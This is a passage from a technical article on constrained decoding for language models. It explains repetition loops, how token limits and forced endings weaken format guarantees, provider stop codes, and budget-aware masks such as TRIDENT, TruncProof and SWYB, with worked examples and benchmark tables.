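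The distortion can make a run endless with brackets, though not with only two acceptable outputs. Let $g$ be the probability that the unmasked model ever closes an open bracket. By the same reasoning as before, $g$ is the smaller solution of $g = 0.2 + 0.3\,g^2$, which is about 0.214. A text with $k$ open brackets leads to an acceptable output with probability $0.5\,g^k$, because the model has to close all $k$ brackets and then draw the end token. The correction therefore multiplies the probability of `(` by $g$ and divides that of `)` by $g$.

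| Next token while a bracket is open | Without mask | With mask | Conditioned on *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.064 |
| `)` | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.936 |
| end token | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The unmasked model usually stops early, so most of its acceptable outputs are short. Masking the end token removes this tendency toward short outputs, whereas conditioning the model on acceptable outputs would preserve it.

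$h$ is hard to compute because it depends on every possible continuation. Discarding and retrying avoids the computation but can take many attempts, about 31 on average in the bracket example. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Lingxiao Li, Salar Rahili and Yiwei Zhao discuss an approximation that estimates $h$ from a collection of earlier outputs. They consider it workable for simple grammars but not for theirs, because the collection would have to represent a huge set of valid programs.

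*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model instead. It generates outputs under the mask, gives each complete output a reward and updates the model accordingly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This can lower the probability of a token that causes a problem fifty tokens later, even when the mask allows that token because some acceptable continuation exists.

### Repetition loops in practice

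Li, Rahili and Zhao's decoder writes scripts for a computer game, such as the effects of a spell. They prove that every script it completes will halt when the game runs it. The proof relies on restrictions in the scripting language: loops stop after 100 rounds, functions cannot call themselves, and effects can trigger one another only three levels deep. The decoder itself has no such guarantee, and they say it may never terminate.

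The decoder was tested with a 32-billion-parameter model on eight prompts, ten times each, and a run counted as failed if it exceeded 1,500 tokens. The only failures were runs that exceeded this limit. The published algorithm samples from all the tokens the mask allows, so top-*k* sampling did not cause them.

In one failed run, the model wrote a slash on a new line, apparently to begin a comment with `//`. The scripting language has no comments, but the previous line lacked its semicolon, so the mask accepted the slash as a division sign. The model then seems to have started the other comment marker, `--`, but the mask blocked the second hyphen. The model went on to write an endless arithmetic expression, with nearly the same terms on every line. A semicolon could have ended it at many points, but by then the text was unlike anything the model would normally follow with one.

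Another run resembles the bracket example. After the mask rejected the model's first choice following `return`, the model wrote `true and`, which was valid but pointless, and then a nested function call. It repeated this pattern inside each new call, so the number of unclosed brackets kept growing.

Grammar designers can remove some loops. Li, Rahili and Zhao note that the division-sign failure would disappear if the grammar did not allow line breaks inside an expression. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its symbols, and users of the Outlines engine reported outputs with endless whitespace. The Outlines developers responded by allowing only a single space. Users of Ollama, a program for running models locally, and of OpenAI's JSON mode have reported similar problems. Developers also commonly penalise recently used tokens, which Li, Rahili and Zhao call ad hoc because it leaves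 the distorted probabilities in place.

Du and colleagues describe a model with two letters in which most runs never finish. After `a`, it writes another `a` with probability 0.7, switches to `b` with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After `b`, it can only write more `b`s, so it is stuck in a loop. Switching is twice as likely as stopping, so only a third of runs finish, even though the chance of entering the loop at any one step is only 20%.

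*Lookahead-then-Verify* found loops in diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a fixed-length output in varying order rather than from left to right. Its method checks after each new token that the text can still be completed. Some outputs were still invalid, and all of them had reached the 256-token maximum. The paper attributes this to repeated content such as spaces and line breaks. It also reports that 256 tokens were sometimes too few for a Java program, so reaching the limit does not prove that a run was looping.

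For comparison, the same study forced the diffusion models to write from left to right under an ordinary mask. This reduced LLaDA-8B's share of valid C++ programs from 74.2% to 66.3%. One failed output from another model repeated the same `if` statement until it reached the limit. Forcing the order also makes a diffusion model's predictions worse, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

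With ten attempts per problem, LLaDA-8B produced at least one valid program for 95.6% of problems without a mask, but for only 66.7% with the forced order and the mask. If each attempt had failed independently with probability 0.337, all ten attempts at a problem would almost never have failed, but the same problems failed nearly every time.

The sampling temperature probably contributed. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so the study's setting of 0.2 raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the fifth power. If a closing token has probability 0.01 and the next token of the loop has 0.99, this setting reduces the closing token's probability to about one in ten billion. The run would still stop eventually with probability one, but not within any practical limit.

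Ordinary left-to-right models did better in the same study. On C++, a mask raised the share of valid outputs from 93.3% to 94.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 93.3% to 98.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. If the mask was exact, the remaining 5.8% and 1.4% were runs that had not finished. Some of these may have been sound programs that needed more tokens.

A run can also miss a time limit because the engine is slow, even if the model isn't looping. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, report that a leading engine made generation about two to nine times slower on grammars such as C++ and a modified version of Python. It timed out on some tasks when handling many runs at once. They sped it up by grouping interchangeable tokens and checking only one from each group, which provably leaves the output unchanged. Generation on the tasks that had timed out then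 took about 1.2 to 2 times as long as without a mask. A token limit would distinguish long outputs from slow engines better than a time limit, although *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) found that raising the token limit from 512 to 4,096 barely increased the share of acceptable JSON.

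## What token limits and forced endings do to a guarantee

Real decoders have a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens a run may emit. If the model has not drawn the end token by then, the decoder returns the text so far, which is called *truncation*. This ensures that every run ends, but it bypasses the end-token rule, on which the soundness of a mask depends. Only the completability rule still applies to a truncated output, so we know only that some continuation would have made the text acceptable.

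Zhang and colleagues write that a token budget can leave a text incomplete even though the grammar allowed every token in it, although masks that account for the remaining budget can avoid this. Their system fills in a program region by region and gives each region its own budget. A region that exhausts its budget yields no completed text.

The usefulness of a completable prefix depends on *L*. A reader who receives `[7,` at least knows that it is the beginning of a list. But if *L* is the set of texts that contain "refund", every text is completable, so the mask guarantees nothing about a truncated output.

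### Requirements that survive a cut

A requirement holds wherever the output is cut off if and only if *L* is prefix-closed. When *L* is prefix-closed, every completable prefix is in *L*, so any cut leaves an acceptable text. Otherwise, some member $w$ has a prefix $u$ outside *L*. The mask allows the decoder to generate $u$ on the way to $w$, and if the budget runs out right after $u$, the decoder returns $u$, which violates the requirement.

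For one fixed budget of *N* tokens, it is enough that every completable prefix of exactly *N* tokens is in *L*, which is a weaker condition. Few requirements meet this condition, but the set of increasing three-digit codes, written one digit per token, meets it for a budget of three tokens, though not for a budget of two.

| Requirement | Possible text at the limit | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| The letters c-a-t never in a row | `The dog chased the` | Yes, and so is every other cut |
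| The whole word "cat" never appears | `The cat`, from `The category` | No |
| Valid JSON | `[7,` | No |
| A disclaimer at the end | `Take two tablets with` | No |
| Every claim followed by its source | `Sales rose (annual report). Costs fell` | No |

A requirement can be a safety property and still fail when the output is truncated. A ban on specific letter sequences holds after truncation, because removing text from the end never creates a new sequence. A ban on the whole word "cat" is also a safety property, but truncation can break it. After `The cat`, the mask would make the model continue the word, but a token limit can stop the run there and leave the banned word in the output.

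A cut affects the last two requirements in the table to different degrees. If each claim needs its source before the next claim begins, a cut leaves at most one claim without a source. Software can trim the text back to the last source, leaving a shorter but acceptable answer. If the cut comes before the disclaimer, trimming does not help, because no earlier stopping point is acceptable. A disclaimer placed at the start remains in the text after any later cut.

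Developers can also choose formats that stay mostly usable when a token limit cuts off the output. A cut anywhere inside one long JSON list leaves invalid JSON. If the model writes one JSON object per line instead, the cut damages only the last line, and every complete line is usable on its own.

### Cut texts that still parse

A cut can also leave a text that is acceptable but means something else. Suppose a model is writing this database command:

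`DELETE FROM orders WHERE year = 2019`

If the budget runs out after `orders`, the truncated text is a valid command that deletes every order. If it runs out after `20`, the command deletes the orders from the year 20. If *L* contains all valid commands, both texts are in *L*, so no syntax check will reject them.

The danger disappears if *L* requires a semicolon at the end of the command. The set is then *prefix-free*: no member is the beginning of a longer member. An output cut off partway never meets a prefix-free requirement, so a test of the delivered text always detects the cut. For commands that software will execute, this is usually better than a requirement that a truncated output can still meet.

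JSON objects are prefix-free if we ignore whitespace after the last brace, because an object is complete only when that brace closes it. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* requires the top level of every JSON schema (a description of the fields and types an output must have) to be an object, so a parser will reject any output that breaks off early. A parser could accept a bare number that was cut short, since `15` and `1500` are both valid JSON.

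The protection covers only the outer structure. In a forum thread about a 2025 model, *Truncated Response Issue with Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview*, one user describes outputs that parsed correctly although the main text inside them stopped mid-sentence. The user had not reached the token limit, and the thread does not establish the cause. A JSON mask could not have prevented this, because it allows the closing quotation mark after any character of an ordinary string.

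### Truncation, forced end tokens and repairs

Truncation leaves the trace without an end token. If the decoder marks the output as unfinished, the run has failed to finish but has not violated a safety property, because a prefix such as `[7,` can still become a valid list.

A decoder can also force an end token at the limit without regard to *L*. The text is the same, but `[7,` followed by an end token is a bad prefix. This turns an unfinished run into one that finished wrongly, and the recipient can no longer tell from the way the run ended that it was cut short. Stop strings have a similar effect. Many services let the caller name a string, such as `END`, that stops generation, and the model may produce that string in the middle of a JSON value.

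A repair program instead adds closing text until the output is in *L*. If the mask was exact, such text always exists because the truncated text is completable. The result satisfies the format, but part of it comes from the program rather than the model.

| Ending | What the mask still guarantees | What the model did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The text is a completable prefix | Where the text stops |
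| Forced end token | The text is a completable prefix, though it looks finished | Where the text stops, and that it counts as finished |
| Inserted closing text | The text is in *L*, provided the repair is correct | Where its own text stops, and everything the repair adds |

Sometimes the repair adds only brackets. Adding a brace to `{"dose_mg": 15` produces a valid object, even if the model was about to write `1500`. The Gemini thread contains a real output where a repair would cause the same kind of error. A model was writing thousands of numbered pairs and hit the limit inside the pair for `key4490`, after `"value44`. Closing the string there would give `key4490` the value that belongs to `key44`.

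In other cases the repair has to invent content. Suppose the schema requires a field `approved` with the value true or false, and the run stops before reaching it. Any closing text that satisfies the schema must contain one of the two values, so the repair program fills in a decision that the user will attribute to the model.

A repaired list can be incomplete without showing it. In the forum post *Gemini API returned truncated JSON response for a paid request* (2026), a user reports sending 500 rows and receiving JSON that broke off mid-row. The user could recover only 163 rows. Adding a closing bracket after the last complete row would make the list valid, but nothing in it would show that 337 rows are missing.

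Any text that software adds after decoding needs its own check, because it can break a requirement that the truncated output met. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends telling readers when a response is incomplete, and its sample code appends a note beginning "Response truncated". If a requirement bans the letters c-a-t in a row, adding this note to a truncated response that met the requirement would violate it, because "truncated" contains those letters.

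The cautious alternative is to discard truncated outputs and try again. Every output the caller accepts is then in *L*, but long outputs become rarer or disappear, and some requests may never succeed. A larger token budget helps if the run would eventually have finished. In the bracket example, a third of runs never finish, so at least a third of attempts fail under any budget.

### What the providers document

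OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer outputs that follow a JSON schema. OpenAI's guide says that responses will always adhere to the schema, and lists among the benefits that developers don't need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. The guide later says that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches the token limit, and its sample code checks for both. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, makes the guarantee conditional on the response containing no refusal and not being interrupted prematurely.

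Anthropic's *Structured outputs* likewise begins with "always valid" output and later lists the exceptions. It says that a response cut off by the token limit may be incomplete and recommends retrying with a higher limit. Google's *Structured outputs* describes the output as syntactically correct JSON and advises developers to validate the values. Its lists of best practices and limitations don't mention token limits or refusals, but Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* documents the codes that report why a model stopped.

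| Why the run stopped | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ended its response | `stop` | `end_turn` | `STOP` |
| The caller's stop string appeared | `stop` | `stop_sequence` | `STOP` |
| The run reached the token limit | `length` | `max_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| The model refused, or a safety system intervened | text in a `refusal` field, or `content_filter` | `refusal` | `SAFETY` |

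The OpenAI codes in the table belong to the Chat Completions interface. OpenAI's newer Responses interface gives each response a status, such as "completed" or "incomplete".

As the second row shows, OpenAI and Google report stop strings with the same code as a normal ending, so callers cannot tell from the code alone whether a stop string cut the JSON short. Anthropic has a separate code for stop strings. It has another for runs that fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, and advises callers to treat those responses as truncated.

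A refusal is a finished output outside *L*. With an exact mask for the schema, the model could not write an ordinary refusal and would have to fill in the fields. The providers therefore make an exception. In effect, they guarantee that a finished output either matches the schema or is a refusal, and they label the refusals. OpenAI's sample refusal has the code `stop` in one interface and the status "completed" in the other, so a caller has to look at the refusal itself. Anthropic returns refusals with HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, so a program that looks only for failed requests will miss them.

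The refusal exception covers unsafe requests but not input unrelated to the schema. OpenAI warns that the model will still try to follow the schema for such input and may make up values. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty fields or a fixed sentence instead. In effect, this gives *L* an output that means there is no answer.

Output may not match the schema exactly even when generation ends normally. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of values that the schema lists. In its example, the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema allows "Conversation topic 3", with no error and no special code. Comparing such values case-insensitively avoids the mismatch. In the Gemini thread, another user reports that JSON was frequently truncated even though the code was `STOP` and the run had used well under its limit. This is one user's account of an older model,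 but parsing every response takes little work and would catch the problem.

A safe program checks for a refusal, then the stop code, then whether the text parses and matches the schema, and finally whether the values make sense. If the text is streamed, the program should delay any action it cannot undo. Anthropic sends the stop code only near the end of a streamed response, so a program that acts on the first fields may be acting on output that never finishes.

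Asking the model to continue a truncated answer does not work well for JSON. Anthropic's documentation shows how to request the rest and join the pieces, which suits prose. But if the second request uses the same schema, its mask starts again from an empty text, so the reply begins with a new opening brace. Callers also cannot prefill the reply with the partial text, because Anthropic does not allow prefilling with JSON outputs.

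The schema rules determine how much missing output validation can detect after a repair. OpenAI requires all fields to be mandatory, so validation fails if a repair closes an object before the last field. Anthropic allows optional fields and places them after the mandatory ones. If a run stops just before an optional field called `conditions`, adding a closing brace produces an object that matches the schema but lacks the conditions. A minimum number of items can reveal missing rows in a list. OpenAI and Google support such minimums, but Anthropic supports only minimums of 0 and 1.

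### Limits on reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the mask usually covers only the answer. Anthropic, for example, does not apply the grammar to the model's thinking, so that the model can reason freely before it writes the JSON. But if the reasoning and the answer share a token budget, the unmasked reasoning can leave too few tokens for the answer.

User reports describe the extreme case, in which the model produces no answer. In *GPT-5 mini returns incomplete response when using web_search_preview due to max_output_tokens limit*, a developer set a strict schema and a limit of 8,000 tokens. The model used them all on reasoning and about 15 to 20 web searches, and produced no JSON. The forum post *Responses API* (2026) describes the same result with other OpenAI models, where the response had the status "incomplete" and contained reasoning but no message.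 The mask worked correctly in both cases, because an empty text is a completable prefix of any requirement that has at least one member.

In the run that broke off at `key4490`, the model used 871 tokens for reasoning and 65,134 for the answer. According to a reply in the thread, both count towards the output total. Another user in the thread set a thinking budget of 4,048 tokens, but the model used 5,928, about 46% more, so the budget was not a strict cap in that run.

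Placing the reasoning inside the JSON applies the mask to it, but the token limit can still cut off the answer. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a maths tutor fills a list called `steps` and then a field called `final_answer`, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model writes the fields in the order of the schema, so if the list of steps is too long, the output ends before the answer. Putting the answer first would protect it, but the model would then have to commit to it before working through the steps. With Anthropic's models, a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may also trigger a refusal.

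A decoder can impose a strict cap by inserting the token that closes the reasoning once the model has used its allowance. The model then writes its answer under the mask, with the rest of the budget available. This is a forced ending, but it comes before the masked part begins, so the format guarantee for the answer is unaffected. The probabilities of different answers do change. Let $r$ be the reasoning up to the cap, and let $s$ range over all the ways in which the model might have finished it. The probability of an answer $a$ changes from

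$$\sum_s p(s \mid r)\,p(a \mid r s) \qquad \text{to} \qquad p(a \mid r)$$

where each answer follows the closing token. The two agree if the remaining reasoning would not have affected the answer. Suppose, though, that the model is adding up five invoices of 300 euros each, and the cap stops it after the third. The running total is 900, and the model may well answer `{"total": 900}`. The JSON is valid, the total is a whole number, and the answer ends normally. A truncated answer would at least have carried a warning.

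Whether to force an answer therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. Suppose 80 of 100 runs finish reasoning within the cap and 90% of their answers are right, while forced answers are right 40% of the time. If the decoder returns nothing for the other 20 runs, the user gets 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, compared with 80 right and 20 wrong, all in the correct format, if it forces an answer.

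## Masks that plan for the token budget

An ordinary mask checks only whether the text can be completed at all, so the model can run out of tokens in the middle of a value. Suppose the output must be a JSON list, each bracket is one token, and the model has written `[[[` with three tokens left. It needs all three to close the brackets. The ordinary mask still allows a fourth opening bracket, because some longer text would be valid, but the list then can't be finished in time. A mask that takes the token budget into account can block that bracket. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, to their knowledge, neither the common open-source engines nor OpenAI's interface guarantees a valid output within a given budget.

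### Completion with a deadline

The vocabulary is finite, so only finitely many members of *L* fit into *N* tokens. "The run ends in *L* within *N* tokens" is therefore always a safety property, even when *L* is infinite, and a mask can fully enforce it. An unfinished text is a bad prefix if every completion takes more tokens than remain.

The *distance to completion* $d(u)$ of a text $u$ is the least number of further tokens that turn it into a member of *L*. It is 0 if $u$ is already in *L*, and infinite if $u$ is not completable. We count only ordinary tokens here, so a service that also counts the end token needs a budget of $N+1$. If $r$ tokens are left after $u$, the budget rule for an ordinary token $v$ is

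$$v \text{ is allowed after } u \iff d(uv) \le r-1$$

After the decoder emits $v$, $r-1$ tokens remain. The mask allows the end token exactly when $u$ is in *L*, as before. With unlimited tokens, the budget rule only requires $d(uv)$ to be finite, which is the ordinary completability rule.

If the empty text has a distance of at most *N*, every run under this mask stops with a member of *L*. We prove by induction that $d(u) \le r$ before every step. This holds at the start by assumption. If it holds before some step and the decoder draws an ordinary token $v$, the rule ensures that $d(uv) \le r-1$, so the inequality holds before the next step too.

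The mask also always allows at least one token. If $d(u) = 0$, it allows the end token. Otherwise, let $v$ be the first token of a shortest completion of $u$. The rest of that completion has $d(u)-1$ tokens, which is at most $r-1$, so the mask allows $v$. After *N* ordinary tokens, $r$ is 0, so $d(u)$ is also 0, the text is in *L*, and the mask allows only the end token. If the run stops earlier, the end-token rule ensures that the text is in *L*.

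A termination proof needs a decreasing quantity, which the basic decoding loop lacks. In this argument, that quantity is $r$, the number of tokens left. The distance $d(u)$ would not suffice on its own because it may rise, as it does whenever the model opens a bracket. The inequality $d(u) \le r$ ensures that the text is acceptable when $r$ reaches zero.

The difference $r - d(u)$ is the slack, the number of tokens left in the budget beyond those a shortest completion needs. Appending a token $v$ lowers the distance by at most 1, because if $uv$ needs $m$ more tokens, $u$ needs at most $m+1$. Each token also lowers $r$ by 1, so the slack never grows. A token that starts a shortest completion leaves the slack unchanged, and any other token reduces it. An opening bracket typically reduces it by two, one for itself and one for the closing bracket it requires.

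*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves the rule for requirements written as finite automata. Under the rule, every output is valid whatever the model and the sampling method. No looser mask guarantees this, because some model would pick the extra token and run out of tokens before completing a valid output. Tokens that the decoder inserts itself, as some decoders do when a format allows only one continuation, also count toward the budget. *N* is the number of tokens left when the masked part begins, so if the model reasons before it answers, the developer has to stop the reasoning while enough tokens remain for the shortest acceptable answer.

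### A worked example

Suppose the output must have the form `{"x":N}`, where `N` is one or more digits from 1 to 9. Each character is one token. The shortest outputs have seven tokens, so $d$ is 7 at the start. With a budget of nine tokens, the mask changes as follows.

| Text so far | Tokens left | Distance | Tokens the mask allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 9 | 7 | `{` |
| `{"x":` | 4 | 2 | any digit |
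| `{"x":7` | 3 | 1 | any digit, `}` |
| `{"x":77` | 2 | 1 | any digit, `}` |
| `{"x":777` | 1 | 1 | `}` |
| `{"x":777}` | 0 | 0 | end token |

The slack is 2 at the start. The first digit uses no slack because every shortest completion includes it, while the second and third each use one token of slack. A fourth digit would leave no token for the brace, so the number can have at most three digits. With a budget of six tokens, the mask would be empty at the first step, so the decoder can report that the budget is too small before it generates anything.

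### When the distance is only an estimate

With a budget, software can in principle compute the exact distance for any *L* whose finished outputs it can check, by trying all sequences of up to $r$ tokens. This works even for the earlier example of a program with a record of its run, for which no algorithm computes the ordinary ideal mask. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{50}$ sequences of length ten, so practical methods use the structure of a grammar instead, and some only estimate the distance.

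If the software underestimates how many tokens it needs to finish, it can no longer guarantee a complete output. In the example, if it leaves the closing brace out of its count, it allows a fourth digit and the run ends at `{"x":7777`. An overestimate is safer but excludes outputs that would have fitted. If the software counts two tokens for the brace, it allows at most two digits, and with a budget of seven tokens it doesn't start at all.

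Overestimates can also leave the decoder stuck. Suppose five tokens remain and a search finds a completion of five. The decoder emits the first of them, but the next search finds only a completion of six tokens, although the remaining four would have sufficed. Every possible next token now appears to exceed the budget. The method in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* prevents this by keeping one verified completion in memory. The decoder switches to a different token only if the model ranks it higher and the software has verified a completion from it within the budget. A poor search may still make the decoder reject a token the model prefers, but the output stays valid.

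A simpler idea is to reserve a fixed number of tokens for the ending. The same paper points out that the number needed depends on what the model has written. A small reserve may not be enough to complete the output, and a large one stops the model too early.

### Working backwards through a finite automaton

If the requirement is a finite automaton that reads whole tokens, software can find out exactly which states are close enough to the end. Dang and colleagues do this with a backward pass. They treat every output as padded to exactly *N* tokens, so a short output stays in an accepting state while padding fills the remaining places. Let $B_r$ be the set of states from which the automaton can reach acceptance in exactly $r$ steps, and let $F$ be the accepting states. Then

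$$B_0 = F, \qquad B_r = \{\, s : \text{some token leads from } s \text{ to a state in } B_{r-1} \,\}$$

With $r$ tokens left, the mask allows a token if it leads to a state in $B_{r-1}$. In the example, $B_0$ contains only the state after the closing brace. $B_1$ adds the state after a digit, $B_2$ adds the state after the colon, and the start state first appears in $B_7$. A state joins $B_k$ once $k$ reaches its distance to the state in $B_0$, and the padding keeps it in all later sets. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* stores only this distance for each state, computed as a shortest path through the automaton.

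Dang and colleagues represent the automaton as matrices of zeros and ones, so that a graphics processor can check all tokens at once. They tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 tool-calling tasks with a 128-token budget. They ran both the ordinary mask and the budget mask inside *sequential Monte Carlo* sampling, which generates several drafts in parallel and repeatedly replaces unpromising drafts with copies of better ones.

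| Format and number of drafts | Valid with ordinary mask | Valid with budget mask |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, 4 drafts | 95.26% | 100% |
| JSON, 16 drafts | 95.40% | 100% |
| Python-like, 4 drafts | 98.12% | 100% |
| Python-like, 16 drafts | 99.20% | 100% |

Quadrupling the number of drafts barely reduced the JSON failures, while the budget mask removed them and added almost no time. Generation took 1.69 milliseconds per token without a mask, 1.83 with the ordinary mask and 1.86 with the budget mask.

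The size of the automaton is a more serious limit. Dang and colleagues describe a tool with fields `x1` to `xn` and `y1` to `yn`, which requires at least one complete pair, such as `x3` and `y3`. A deterministic automaton has to track which fields have appeared, so its size grows exponentially with *n*. They therefore use nondeterministic automata, which can be in several states at once and follow a separate branch for each pair, so their size grows only linearly. For the SQL grammar in their tests, the nondeterministic automaton over tokens had 31,858 states, and the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic one.

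*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, where the output length is fixed before generation begins.

### "Eventually" with a deadline

Linear temporal logic is a notation for requirements on sequences, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Eventually *a*" is a standard example of a liveness property on infinite traces. On finite traces, it requires *a* to occur before the trace ends.

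*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) translates such formulas into finite automata. It weights each transition by the number of tokens in its word and computes distances with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. In the paper's example, the text must contain "cat", which takes one token, and "politician", which takes three, before it ends. The end token counts towards the budget here.

| Written so far | Still needed | Distance |
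|---|---|---|
| neither word | both words, end token | 5 |
| "cat" | "politician", end token | 4 |
| "politician" | "cat", end token | 2 |
| both words | end token | 1 |
| both words and the end token | nothing | 0 |
| the end token too early | impossible | ∞ |

As with the required word "refund", an ordinary mask can only withhold the end token. With a limit of 32 tokens, the budget rule does not restrict the text until there are just enough tokens left for the missing words and the end token. From then on, it allows only those.

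A word forced in at the last moment usually makes a bad sentence, so the TRIDENT decoder also raises the scores of useful tokens earlier. If a token starts or completes a needed word, the decoder moves its score towards the highest score at that step. The strength of the push lies between 0 and 1. With $d$ for the distance and $r$ for the tokens left, it is

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\min} + (1-\alpha_{\min}) \min\!\left(1, \left(\frac{d}{r}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

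With $\alpha_{\min} = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and both words missing, $\alpha$ is 0.58 when 32 tokens are left, 0.75 when 10 are left and 1 when 5 are left. At that point, a token that makes progress scores at least as high as the model's most probable token.

The pseudocode can fail on words of several tokens because it updates the distance only when a word is complete. Suppose the output already contains "cat" and exactly four tokens remain, so the model must write "politician" and stop. After the first token of "politician", the true distance is 3, but the pseudocode still uses 4 with three tokens left. It therefore blocks the only tokens that could finish the output within the budget. The soundness proof assumes that a valid next token always exists, which is false here. An automaton that reads tokens instead of words avoids the problem.

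Collura and colleagues asked models for a sentence containing given words in a given order. Llama 8B with TRIDENT and 64 parallel candidates satisfied every constraint. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 (an early reasoning model), which had the constraints only in the prompt, satisfied 73.9% and 99.8% of them. The TRIDENT sentences were about as close to the human reference sentences as those of the larger models, slightly better on two of four measures and slightly worse on the other two. So the guarantee did little harm to quality here, but the sentences were short and 64 candidates leave a lot of room for choice. Long formulas can also be a problem, since the automaton can grow exponentially with the formula.

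### Reading the distance from a parser's stack

Finite automata cannot track brackets nested to arbitrary depth. For JSON, *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) relies on the grammar being *LL(1)*, meaning that a parser can always choose the right grammar rule by looking only at the next symbol. Such a parser works from the top down, and its stack lists everything still to come. The distance is then roughly the total number of tokens needed for the items on the stack.

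Before decoding, the software computes the fewest tokens needed to finish each basic symbol, such as a number or a bracket, from every state of the small automaton that recognises it. It uses these figures to compute the fewest tokens needed to write each larger unit of the grammar, such as a whole object. This takes about five seconds. During decoding, it considers each candidate token together with the next one or two basic symbols. It adds the number of tokens needed to finish those symbols to the number needed for the remaining stack, and blocks the candidate if the total exceeds the budget.

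The estimate can be too high. If the vocabulary contains `]]` as a single token, two nested lists can close in one step, but counting stack symbols gives two. Considering two symbols together removes some of this error. The guarantee still holds because every estimate is the length of a real token sequence that the decoder could emit.

Kato and Tarashima tested TruncProof on 100 tasks in which a model had to turn a description into a JSON object. They set the budget to 1.1 times the length of the reference answer, which leaves hardly any slack. The table gives the results for Gemma2-2B. An output counts as an exact match if it parses to the same object as the reference answer.

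| Method | Valid JSON | Matches schema | Exact match | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, greedy | 1% | 1% | 0% | 21.8 |
| SynCode, greedy | 4% | 3% | 0% | 23.5 |
| XGrammar, greedy | 5% | 5% | 3% | 22.1 |
| Outlines, greedy | 36% | 33% | 22% | 458.7 |
| TruncProof, greedy | 100% | 62% | 21% | 25.7 |
| TruncProof, beam search | 100% | 85% | 37% | 60.8 |
| TruncProof, tree search | 100% | 86% | 58% | 518.1 |

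With Llama2-7B, every TruncProof output was again valid, and exact matches rose from 2% with greedy decoding to 29% with beam search and 41% with tree search. Across both models, 1% to 36% of the outputs from methods without budget planning were valid JSON. These methods failed mainly because the models used tokens on spaces and line breaks. Asking for compact output in the prompt helped only a little, and it reduced the share of valid outputs from 36% to 17% for Outlines with Gemma2-2B.

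The budget was much tighter than in ordinary use, so these percentages exaggerate how often truncation happens in practice. TruncProof enforced only general JSON syntax, so the schema column also depends on how well the model followed the schema, which it knew only from the prompt.

### Distances for context-free grammars

Many useful grammars are not LL(1). SWYB, the decoder in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, accepts any context-free grammar and turns it into a pushdown automaton. Since no table can cover the automaton's infinitely many configurations, SWYB computes distances to acceptance only for stacks up to a chosen height, working backwards from acceptance and adding up token costs. When decoding reaches a configuration that is missing from the table, SWYB tries to compute its distance then, and discards the configuration if it cannot find a completion.

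Each number is an upper bound on the tokens needed to finish the output. A completion within that bound is known, but a shorter one may exist. If the initial estimate exceeds the budget, SWYB reports that it cannot certify a completion.

At each step, SWYB examines the model's most probable tokens and adds some from the automaton, because the most probable tokens might all lead too far from the end. It keeps only candidates with a known completion within the budget and, much as TRIDENT does, raises the scores of those that make progress. The paper's proof by induction resembles the one above. The text so far has a known completion, and its first token is always among those added from the automaton, so at least one candidate always has a distance no greater than the number of tokens left.

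A toy language in the paper consists of balanced brackets followed by an `x`, with a budget of three tokens. After `(`, two tokens remain. A second `(` would leave only one token, but finishing the string with `))x` would take three, so SWYB blocks it. The model can write only `x` or `()x`.

Preparation took 0.29 seconds on average for a JSON schema, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries. The software can reuse the result for every prompt with the same grammar.

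With a budget of 120 tokens, all SWYB outputs from three models were syntactically valid for JSON, SQL and temporal logic formulas. All the JSON outputs also matched the schema. The paper then ran the same JSON tests on other methods with budgets from 512 to 4,096 tokens. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B as the share of outputs that were valid JSON, followed by the share that matched the schema.

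| Method | 120 tokens | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 96% / 89% | 98% / 90% | 98% / 90% |
| Outlines | 94% / 90% | 99% / 91% | 99% / 91% |
| SynCode | 88% / 79% | 100% / 83% | 100% / 83% |
| SWYB | 100% / 100% | not tested | not tested |

Raising the budget from 120 to 512 tokens made most of the invalid outputs valid, so most of them had been too long for the smaller budget. Further increases changed almost nothing. At the larger budgets, 79% to 93% of outputs matched the schema across the three models.

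The paper attributes the remaining gap to masks that give no signal about when to stop opening new structures. That can explain runs that never finish, but it cannot explain why 17% of SynCode's outputs violated the schema even though all of them were valid JSON. An exact mask for the schema would prevent such violations in finished outputs, so SynCode's mask must have enforced a looser constraint. SWYB used a separate grammar for each schema, so its perfect schema score comes from both the grammar and the distances, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

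SynCode's running times show the value of a stopping signal. The average time per output rose from 13 seconds with a budget of 512 tokens to 114 seconds with 4,096, roughly doubling whenever the budget doubled, so many runs must have used the whole budget. Since the outputs were still valid, the model was probably adding whitespace after the last brace, which JSON permits.

### Valid endings that are poor answers

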